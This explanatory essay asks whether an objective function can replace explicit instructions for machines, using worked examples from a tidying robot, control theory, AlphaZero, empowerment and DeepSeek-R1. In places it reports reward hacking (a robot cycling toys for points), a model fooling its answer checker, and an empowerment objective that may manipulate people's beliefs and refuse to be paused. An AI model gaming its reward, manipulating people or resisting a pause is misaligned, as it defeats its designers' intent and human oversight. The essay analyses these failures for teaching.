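# Formulas and instructions: whether an equation can specify what a machine should do

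## What is the difference between giving instructions and giving a formula to optimise?

A person can specify a machine's behaviour in two ways. Explicit instructions are a procedure or list of rules that fixes which action the machine takes in which circumstances. An objective function, or formula for short, is a mathematical expression that scores outcomes or behaviour, and the machine has to find behaviour that makes the score as high as possible, or as low as possible if the score measures something undesirable.

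Most ordinary software follows instructions, while much of artificial intelligence optimises a formula. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the second approach the standard model of his field: "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". He notes that control engineers work the same way when they minimise a cost function, as do statisticians who minimise an expected loss and economists who maximise utility or profit. Russell thinks the standard model is an unworkable foundation for further progress, because outside the laboratory people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. If he is right, an equation will rarely be enough to specify what a machine should do.

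### A robot that tidies a room

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a living room. A book, a mug and three toys lie on the floor, and a vase stands on a low table in the middle. As a procedure, the job might look like this:

1. Go to the nearest object on the floor and pick it up.
2. If it is a toy, put it in the toy box. If it is a book, put it on the shelf. If it is a mug, put it on the kitchen tray.
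3. Repeat until the floor is clear, then return to the charging dock.

Anyone can read this procedure and predict roughly what the robot will do, which is a large merit. But it has no rule for a sock, or for a phone charger that is still plugged in. The robot will take apart a half-built tower of bricks, because the bricks are toys on the floor. The procedure also doesn't mention the vase, though a person would walk round the table without being told. The programmer can add a rule for each of these cases, and then more rules for the exceptions.

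As a formula, the job might look like this:

score = objects put in place − 0.1 × minutes taken − 5 × breakages

The formula doesn't specify a first step or a route. The sock is no longer a problem, provided somebody has defined where socks go. But somebody also has to write or train a lot of perception software to measure "in place" and "breakage". The tower of bricks still counts as toys out of place, and the formula has no term for the cat, noise at midnight, or the coffee left in the mug.

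A missing term does a different kind of damage from a missing rule. A robot with no rule for socks will probably leave the sock where it is, but a robot whose formula has no term for the cat in effect gives the cat a weight of zero, and will accept any amount of trouble for the cat in exchange for the smallest gain elsewhere. In a list of practical accident problems in machine learning, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. Their example was a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its way.

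*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) recounts how a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. It argues that designers cannot feasibly anticipate every such side effect and encode it in advance. This is a problem for instructions as well as formulas, because a list of rules that did not mention animal mess would have left the floor in the same condition.

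### The robot's choices in numbers

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour from numerical rewards. The *environment* is everything the robot acts on, including the room, the furniture and the cat. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where each object is and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the robot does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot can meet.

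A *reward function* gives a number at each step. Take one step to be a minute. The tidying formula then becomes a reward of +1 whenever the robot puts an object in its place, −0.1 for the minute that has gone by, and −5 for anything it breaks. (A reward like this, which depends only on the latest step and on nothing earlier, is a *Markov reward*.) The *discounted return* adds the rewards up over time and gives later ones less weight:

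$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives one minute later counts nine tenths as much.

Now let the robot shelve the book in the first minute and then go for the mug, which lies on the far side of the table. It can walk round, which uses up the second minute, and deliver the mug in the third. The return over three steps is

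$$0.9 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.81 \times 0.9 = 0.9 - 0.09 + 0.729 = 1.539$$

Or it can reach across the table, past the vase, deliver the mug in the second minute and use the third for a toy.

| Plan | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round the table | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.539 |
| Reach across, vase survives | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.439 |
| Reach across, vase breaks | 0.9 | −4.1 | 0.9 | −2.061 |

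Whether the vase will survive is uncertain, so the robot maximises the *expected* return, the average over the possible outcomes. If reaching across breaks the vase with probability p, the expected return of that plan is 2.439 − 4.5p. This is higher than the return from walking round the table whenever p is below 0.2. So a robot that maximises the formula perfectly will run a 19% risk of smashing the vase in order to put away one more toy in three minutes. Whoever chose the penalty of 5 probably did not intend this. If the penalty is w instead of 5, the threshold is 1/w, so a family that would tolerate a risk of one in a thousand needs a penalty of 1,000.

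The ranking of plans depends only on the proportions between the three weights, so multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) make the general point in *The syntax and semantics of goals*: rewards get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they express, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

The *optimiser* is the search, planning or learning process that finds behaviour with a high score. A planner compares options, such as those in the rows of the table, before the robot moves. A learning system tries out many behaviours in training and shifts the policy towards those that scored higher. The robot later runs the policy in the house, and the formula may remain only in the training program. Either way, the optimiser has a lot to work out. The formula has only three terms, but a policy needs an action for every state. If each of the five objects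 can be in any of ten places and the robot in any of twenty positions, there are two million states, even without counting the vase.

### What the designer wants, what the formula scores, what the robot does

People use the phrase "the robot's goal" for three different things. The *intended objective*, written $r^*$, is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. Here, that is a room the family can live in, with nothing spoilt on the way. The *proxy objective*, written $\hat r$, is the formula the system gets. The third is the behaviour the optimiser finds.

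Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal, the design and the revealed specification. The AI company DeepMind used the same labels and glossed them as wishes, blueprint and behaviour, Analytics India Magazine reported. Rudner and Toner's example is a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the robot to put the mug in its new place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything around it. The designer might write an expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. Distance is presumably in the formula because it is easy to measure, but keeping a distance from objects is a different requirement from not breaking them.

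The tidying formula has a gap of this sort. It adds a point each time the robot puts an object in its place, but subtracts nothing when the robot takes an object out. Once the room is tidy, the robot can lift a toy from the box (−0.1) and drop it back a minute later (+0.9). Each such cycle is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, whereas going back to the dock and stopping the clock earns nothing. A capable enough optimiser will find this cycle, and the robot will keep taking toys out and putting them back. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy while failing the intended objective. The designer can fix it by adding a fourth term to the formula that subtracts a point whenever an object leaves its place, which lowers the value of the cycle to −1.1 + 0.81 = −0.29.

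Whether more training will help depends on which gap a failure falls into. If the robot drops mugs because its grip is poor, its behaviour falls short of the proxy, and more training should help. The robot with the toy box is doing what earns a high score under the proxy, so more training only reinforces the wrong behaviour.

A proxy can still be useful. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has made much of its progress on tasks where a good-enough proxy is easy to find. In image classification, for example, the number of mistakes on a fixed set of labelled pictures has worked well enough as a proxy for the ability to classify any picture.

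### Why the formula is attractive

A formula is short, and it also covers situations that nobody listed. If someone moves the toy box into the hall, the procedure takes the robot to an empty corner. The formula doesn't need to change, because the optimiser can work out a new route from a new map of the house. Abel and Ho regard this as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Their example is a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching is important for doing so. The runner starts stretching, but the goal stays the same.

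Goals also combine more easily than behaviours do. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that in one situation has the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two best paths may take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals first and then finding the best path gives a route that passes both small cheeses. Similarly, a family that wants a tidy room and also wants quiet can add a noise term to the formula and run the optimiser again. With instructions, they would have to work out by hand how to merge a tidying procedure with one for keeping quiet.

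Someone who writes a formula also doesn't need to know how to do the job. Somebody has to be able to score how tidy a room is, but that is usually easier than working out the best way to tidy it. An optimiser might find that the robot saves time by carrying the toy box around as a tray, even if nobody had thought of that. The same freedom to find unplanned methods led to the night with the toy box.

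Computer science has an older form of this distinction. A procedural program lists steps, while a declarative program describes the problem and leaves the steps to the machine. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker, which users would improve just by making statements to it. He noticed that people instruct machines mainly in imperatives, but instruct one another mainly by describing the situation and adding a few imperatives about what they want. He argued that imperative procedures run faster and require no previous knowledge in the machine. Declarative sentences, in his view, let the machine use its existing knowledge and the logical consequences of what it is told, and their order matters less, which makes afterthoughts easier to add.

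Robert Kowalski later summarised the distinction as "algorithm = logic + control". Frühwirth and Abdennadher (2003), in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, explain the logic as the "what", the knowledge of the problem, and the control as the "how", the way a program uses that knowledge to reach a solution. An objective function is declarative in this sense, with the optimiser as its control, and, as McCarthy's comparison implies, finding the "how" takes computation. It also goes further than a typical declarative program, which describes conditions that a solution must meet. An objective function assigns a number to every outcome, so it determines how many toys the vase is worth, whether or not its author considered that trade-off.

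### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated the *reward hypothesis*, which applies this approach to every goal. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number, so tidiness, the safety of the vase and a quiet night would all have to go into the same sum.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, note that if Sutton's reward hypothesis holds and intelligence is, as McCarthy defined it, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Silver and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go further and propose that maximising reward is enough to drive most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Their claim is about what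 an agent will become in pursuit of a reward. Sutton's hypothesis is the one that bears on specification, because it concerns what a reward can express.

Few researchers now treat Sutton's hypothesis as simply true or false. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that its truth depends on what "goals and purposes" means. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says Sutton meant the hypothesis as a way to organise thought about goals, and warns that writing down a reward function restricts which goals are possible. For instance, any two outcomes must be comparable. Bowling and colleagues prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy a set of axioms.

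Even where the hypothesis holds, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists, not that anyone can write it. For a single fixed policy, it is easy to show that one exists. Take any complete list of instructions, one action per state, and define a reward of 1 for the action on the list and 0 for every other action. Maximising this reward reproduces the instructions exactly, but the formula now contains the whole list, and the optimiser only has to look up each action. Bowling and colleagues make the related complaint that defining a goal by the behaviour it calls for reduces the agent's computation to executing a policy that somebody has already settled. A formula is worth having when it is much shorter than the policy it produces.

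Whether an equation can replace instructions therefore involves several questions. The first is whether a formula of a given kind can express the goal at all. The second is whether it can stay short while doing so. The tidying formula has already grown from three terms to four and still leaves out the cat. The third is how much harm a mistake would do, which depends on the optimiser as well as the formula. A penalty of 5 where the family needed 1,000 is harmless if the robot's optimiser never finds the reach across the table, but harmful if it does. The same questions apply to the alternatives, since the procedure did no better with the tower of bricks. These alternatives include fuller rules, principles in ordinary language that a machine must interpret, objectives that a machine learns from people, and mathematical definitions that pick out good behaviour indirectly.

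## Where has a formula replaced hand-written instructions, and what else did the work?

In *linear-quadratic control*, a formula completely replaces instructions. Engineers have used the method since the 1960s to hold aircraft, ships and chemical plants near a chosen operating point. "Linear" means that the machine's next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the control signal. "Quadratic" means that the quantity to be minimized is a sum of squares.

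The smallest example is a cart on a rail. Let x be the cart's distance from a mark, in metres, and let u be the distance the controller moves it in one second:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$$

The controller has to make this total cost as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left( x_t^2 + R\,u_t^2 \right)$$

The first term penalises distance from the mark and the second penalises effort, with R as the price of effort. Neither equation contains a move for any position. To find the moves, let V(x) be the lowest total cost that any policy can reach from x. Every term in the cost is a square, so doubling the starting distance and all the moves multiplies the total by four. V(x) must therefore equal px² for some number p. The best move minimises this second's cost plus the cost of everything after it:

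$$p x^2 = \min_u \left[ x^2 + R u^2 + p (x+u)^2 \right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −px/(R + p). Substituting this back gives p² = p + R, so

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4R}}{2}, \qquad u = -\frac{x}{p}$$

With R = 1, p is 1.618 and the control law is u = −0.618x. With R = 10, p is about 3.70 and the law is roughly u = −0.27x. A cart that starts ten metres out then moves like this:

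| Price of effort | Start | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 10 | 3.82 | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R = 10 | 10 | 7.30 | 5.33 | 3.89 | 2.84 |

The first cart comes within ten centimetres of the mark after five seconds, the second after fifteen. Changing one number changed the move at every position on the rail. The control law here is as short as the cost function, and somebody could have written it as the instruction "go back 61.8% of the way", but they would have needed the calculation to find the figure. For an aircraft with a dozen state variables, the same calculation produces a matrix of such figures.

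The formula also needed a correct model of the cart, an exact solver, and a cost function that matched what the engineer wanted. If the motor is really four times as strong as the equation assumes, the R = 1 law sends the cart from 10 metres to −14.7, then to 21.7, and so on outwards. The algebra provides the exact solver, so there is no better policy left to find. The cost function treats a metre to the left of the mark as exactly as bad as a metre to the right, which is wrong if there is a wall just to the right.

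### AlphaZero

Chess also has an exact model (its rules) and an objective that everyone accepts (the result of the game), but it has no exact solver. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

It works with a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and puts out two things, a probability **p** for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result. The search then uses the rules to play out lines from the position, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly, and arrives at improved move probabilities **π**. The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

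$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi} \cdot \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the estimate towards the actual result, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. For chess, the program played 44 million games against itself.

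AlphaZero's designers wrote no opening theory and no table of piece values. Conventional chess programs had both, and made up for imperfect judgement with speed. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found successful hand-written heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn from databases of human games or from self-play. The book credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

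The formula replaced the instructions, but it also needed the rules, a great deal of computing, and an opponent that was always exactly as good as the learner. The rules let the search look ahead without error. They also let the program practise quickly in simulation, whereas a household robot could not practise for 44 million evenings.

DeepMind later removed part of this support with MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero learns its own model of how a game develops and uses it to plan, though its reward still comes from outside the system. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games and set new records on Atari video games. Planning therefore doesn't require a hand-written model if there is enough experience to learn one from.

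Even in chess, the reward involves a small choice about how much a draw is worth. A value of 0 puts a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss. A player who needs to win the last round of a tournament would put it much closer to a loss and play differently.

### AIXI, or what is left when the optimiser is perfect

It is possible to write an equation for an agent that needs no model and no practice games at all. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 under the name AIXI. At step k, the agent takes the action

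$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easier to read from the right. Each q is a program that outputs a particular sequence of observations o and rewards r when given the agent's actions, so it serves as a hypothesis about what world the agent is in. The programs run on a universal computer U, and a program of length ℓ(q) gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out of the sum. The alternating maxima and sums to the left represent planning, in which the agent picks the best action, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, picks the best action after that, and so on up to a final step m.

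Nobody can compute this formula, because its sum covers all possible programs and no procedure can determine in general which of them will ever produce the required output. Researchers have built simplified versions that learn to play very small games.

Hutter's AIXI equation includes the model and the solver, which the cart's controller got from an engineer and AlphaZero got from rules and computing. But the rewards $r_k, \ldots, r_m$ come from outside the equation, together with the observations. The equation specifies how to pursue rewards, but somebody else has to decide what earns them, however good the optimiser is.

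### Equations with no stated goal

Some researchers have tried to fill it with a quantity that depends only on the physics of the situation. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent-looking behaviour appears when a force pushes a system towards states with many possible futures:

$$F(X_0, \tau) = T_c \, \nabla_X S_c(X, \tau) \big|_{X_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the entropy of the paths the system might take over the next τ seconds from state X. It is high when many paths are about equally likely, and low when one path is nearly certain. The force points in the direction that increases this entropy fastest, and $T_c$ sets its strength. There are no other free parameters.

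Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the middle. A cart swung up a hanging pole and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart. In a puzzle based on experiments with chimpanzees and crows, a large disc knocked a small disc into a tube too narrow for the large one, which freed a third disc inside. In the fourth system, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross described the work as a grand unified theory of intelligence and told reporters that his system "does not require the explicit specification of a goal", according to Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*.

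The simulations contain more than the equation, however. Somebody decided which parts of each system the force should act on. In the string puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling separately, and offset the starting positions so that timing mattered. Interesting behaviour appeared only if the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and τ was long enough, for instance longer than the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. The equation also sets a goal, which is to keep many futures open. This goal is easy to miss because an upright pole and a freed disc happen to be what the audience hoped for. An overhead crane can be modelled as the same cart and pole, but its operator wants the load to hang still, and this equation would swing it into the air.

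Critics also dispute whether the equation explains even the simple cases. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, worked through the entropy in discrete time. The entropy of a path is a sum of contributions from its steps, and each contribution depends only on the random noise at that step. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, as he says it was in the published examples, the entropy is the same from every starting state, so its gradient and the force are both zero. Walls that absorbed the particle would change the result, but he adds that the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls, and that the published walls were elastic. Kappen allows that hidden variables might make the equation work for the two disc puzzles, but not for the box or the pole. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, who had derived similar forces from a different thermodynamic model, called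 the claim about maximising future paths "only partially true".

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*, mainly for how it was promoted. The science writer Philip Ball defended it at first, but partly withdrew his defence in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) after watching a video for Wissner-Gross's start-up that seemed to promise automated stock trading. He still thought the paper was reasonable exploratory physics. Ball also quotes a more general remark by Davis that physicists may be taken with a short equation whose results look a little like intelligence, but AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and "care very little about parsimony", since useful programs seldom have it.

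### Empowerment

A related quantity has held up better. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits of information that the action A gives about the later sensor state S′. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Take an agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stay put. On open floor it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. At the end of a corridor it can reach two squares, so its empowerment is 1 bit, and in a locked cell it is 0 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment will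 leave the dead end and head for the open floor.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivated the measure with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no wine in the house, because it keeps an option open. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, showed that empowerment and a variant of causal entropic forcing are special cases of one more general quantity, and built a controller that balances an inverted pendulum with no external reward. Empowerment counts only the variety that the agent can bring about, not the variety that comes from noise, so Kappen's objection doesn't carry over directly.

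But besides the formula, an empowerment maximiser needs a model of how its actions affect the world. Somebody has to choose its horizon and decide what counts as an action or a sensor. It also needs a way to calculate empowerment, and Tiomkin and colleagues note that no efficient general method is known. Their own method relies on the assumption that the controls are weak.

More seriously, empowerment may not be what anyone wants. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek out a goal state where its empowerment is low. It will acquire the corkscrew, but it has no reason to open the wine, because it could never seal the bottle again. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) shows that, under an assumption about how rationally the agent acts, empowerment gives a lower bound on the agent's expected reward averaged over many goals. That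 bound is useful when the goal isn't yet known, but it guarantees little about any particular goal.

The formula also counts all options equally, even though some are worth more than others. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that gets stuck flipping a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to control. A dial with a thousand positions offers about 10 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for the open floor. The paper compares this to addictive computer games. According to the paper, all information-based rewards have this problem, and it probably can't be solved within the agent.

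An assistant might instead maximise somebody else's empowerment, so that it helps people without having to guess their goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues tried this with a programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They reasoned that a programmer who types predictable code has little influence over the future, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. For each point in a human-written program, they took the longest continuation whose estimated probability under a language model stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest it. If the next four words have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19, so with a threshold of 0.5 the suggestion stops after the third word.

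In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. That is a good result for a small study of one kind of work, but the equation did not produce it alone. The language model could already predict how code tends to continue, human programmers wrote the training text, and Ellis and colleagues chose the threshold that determines how much the assistant takes over. They relate this procedure to empowerment itself through an approximate bound that holds under certain assumptions.

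The formula also covers only the person it names. It is much more sophisticated than the one in the example of the household robot and the cat, but it has the same problem. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment, and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. This was a side effect of helping the user, since the assistant sometimes moved boxes out of the user's way and into the bystander's.

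### Answers that a program can check

The most important recent case comes from large language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. It trained R1-Zero without worked examples of reasoning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct answer and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in a fixed format. A program could check both parts, and it could test correctness by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running a piece of code. During training the model began to reflect on its own reasoning and try alternative approaches, though the developers gave it no instructions on how to reason.

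The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers to the same question. It then scores each answer against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 right ones get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

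It follows that the formula can only strengthen what the model already does now and then. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of such groups. A model that solves it once in a million attempts will have a success in about one group in 60,000, which for practical purposes is never. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had already learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, including many people's attempts at mathematics. So the reward replaced the instructions on how to reason, but pretraining supplied the raw material. People also had to supply questions with answers that a machine can verify. (Even then, a model may learn to fool the checker.)

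R1-Zero's reward did not measure readability, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's output was hard to read and tended to mix languages. To make the finished R1, the developers first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They added a reward for keeping to one language. Then they trained on further selected examples, including ordinary writing, and ran a last stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, points out that this last stage no longer relied on rules alone, because no rule can check whether an answer is helpful. The developers also used neural networks trained to predict human preferences.

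The formula worked best on tasks where, as in chess, a rule can check the result. For the rest, DeepSeek went back to examples and human judgement. A wrong proof fails the reader, and so does a correct proof that mixes two languages, but the original formula could detect only the first problem.

### Reward is enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues claimed that reward can drive nearly all the abilities of intelligence. Their example was a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. They argued that, to do well, the robot would need perception to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, memory to find them, motor control to handle them, language to predict a mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

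Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot will need no such thing, because it could keep the kitchen clean for ever by getting rid of the dishes, the pets, the children and the parents. Designers therefore have to add constraints, and "the more the robot *can* do, the more it has to be constrained". Glukhov accepts that the constraints could be put into the reward, but an intelligent person would have to do this, and revise them whenever a parakeet or a toddler joins the family. The robot can't learn the constraints by trial and error, since nobody would let it find out by experiment that killing is bad. Someone also has to give it examples of "clean", from spotless wine glasses to the absence of smells, and decide which matters most when time is short.

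This is only partly successful as an argument about abilities. A robot that disposed of a whole family would need perception, motor control and quite possibly social intelligence, so much of what Silver and colleagues predicted might still appear. The argument is much stronger when applied to specification. The cart can only move along its rail, and AlphaZero can only make legal moves, so it can't win by tipping over the board. A very short formula is safe in both cases because the environment allows so few actions, but a robot with hands in a house isn't limited in this way.

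Still, Glukhov's rule is probably too simple. Yang and colleagues found that a more capable assistant in their grids did not always do more harm to the bystander, and that changing the objective greatly altered the rate of harm even in the same layout. A more capable assistant has more ways to go wrong, but also more ways to help one person without blocking another, and an objective that counts both people may lead it to use the helpful ones.

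By contrast, an undated essay in the newsletter Interconnects, also called *Reward is not enough*, argues that although some exact function describing a person's aims probably exists, it may not be worth looking for. The function may change over time, and small errors in it might do more harm than finding it would do good. Games are the exception, since they come with a score.

### How people write rewards in practice

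Where no score exists, someone has to invent one. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning practitioners. Of those who answered, 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% thought their rewards were suboptimal. Designers use trial and error mostly because a reward that matches the goal perfectly may still be useless for training. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, an untrained system that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards and adjust them until the system learns.

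Booth and colleagues showed in computational experiments that a designer adjusting a reward can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that the same reward works badly with another. Such a reward contains corrections for the quirks of a particular optimiser as well as a description of the goal.

They also watched experts design rewards for a simulated animal on a small grid, with food in one place and water in another. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is to keep it well fed as much of the time as possible. The experts typically scored each situation separately by how good it seemed, which led to mistakes because the learner maximises the *sum* of the points. For example, "hungry but not thirsty" seems better than "hungry and thirsty", so it gets a few points. If it gets too many, the best policy is to stand beside the water for ever and never eat.

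Language models can take over much of the trial and error. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task. GPT-4 wrote a batch of candidate reward functions in code. The system trained a robot policy with each candidate, measured how well the policy did the task, and returned the best candidate to GPT-4 with a summary of the training results. GPT-4 then wrote an improved batch. Over 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. With an added training curriculum, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

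Those figures describe a model from 2023, and there is no reason to assume later models can't do better. But the experiment couldn't show whether any model can work out what people want, such as what a family wants from its kitchen robot, because people had already written a measure of success for each task. *Eureka* used that measure to choose between candidate formulas. GPT-4 had to find a formula that a learner could train on to reach the given goal, and the human experts it beat had the same task.

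*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) attempts that harder kind of problem. It sets out principles that a measure of human power should satisfy, then constructs an objective that would have an AI system increase people's power and distribute it fairly among them and over time. Someone still has to choose some numbers, such as those that set how much the near term counts and how smoothly power should develop. The paper also lists unintended behaviour that the objective might produce, including strategic manipulation of people's beliefs and an occasional refusal to be paused. To address the manipulation, it suggests adding a term that penalises the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what they actually do. The tidying robot's designer added a fourth term for much the same reason, after noticing what the robot could do with the toy box.

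## Which behaviours can a reward formula express, and which can it not?

A reward function can always specify a single policy by rewarding only the actions that policy would take, but people seldom want one exact policy. A family that wants a tidy room will accept many ways of tidying it, and would rather the machine be slow than drop a mug. Whether a reward can express a task therefore depends on whether the task is defined as one policy, a set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of better and worse ones.

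Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task might be a set of acceptable policies. It might be an ordering of policies, with some great, some passable and some terrible. Or it might be an ordering of trajectories (fixed-length sequences of states and actions), such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or just get to the halfway point in under twenty".

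A reward function expresses an ordering if the returns follow the same order. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. A looser version lets the acceptable policies earn different amounts, provided that each earns more than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which do not depend on earlier history.

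### Two lamps

Suppose a robot passes through the kitchen and then the hall every evening, leaving the lamp in each room on or off. The family wants exactly one lamp on overnight and doesn't mind which. The robot's state is just the room it is in. Let k₁ and k₀ be the rewards for leaving the kitchen lamp on and off, and h₁ and h₀ the same for the hall.

| Kitchen | Hall | Total reward | Acceptable? |
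|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | k₁ + h₀ | yes |
| off | on | k₀ + h₁ | yes |
| on | on | k₁ + h₁ | no |
| off | off | k₀ + h₀ | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to k₁ + k₀ + h₁ + h₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum M, the unacceptable pair must also add up to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and the robot earns as much by leaving the whole house dark as by following an acceptable policy. Discounting multiplies the hall rewards by γ, but the argument still holds. The looser version also fails, because two numbers can't both be smaller than two others and have the same sum.

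Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example, with two states and two actions, to prove that for each of the three kinds of task, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function can express the task (Theorem 4.1). They add that changing the discount factor, or the way the agent moves between the two states, would not make the task in this example expressible.

The theorem establishes only that some such pairs exist. Abel and Ho later restated it informally as a claim about every finite environment, which is a stronger claim and is false for the smallest ones. With a single lamp, a reward can favour "on", favour "off" or make them tie, and these are all the possible sets of acceptable policies.

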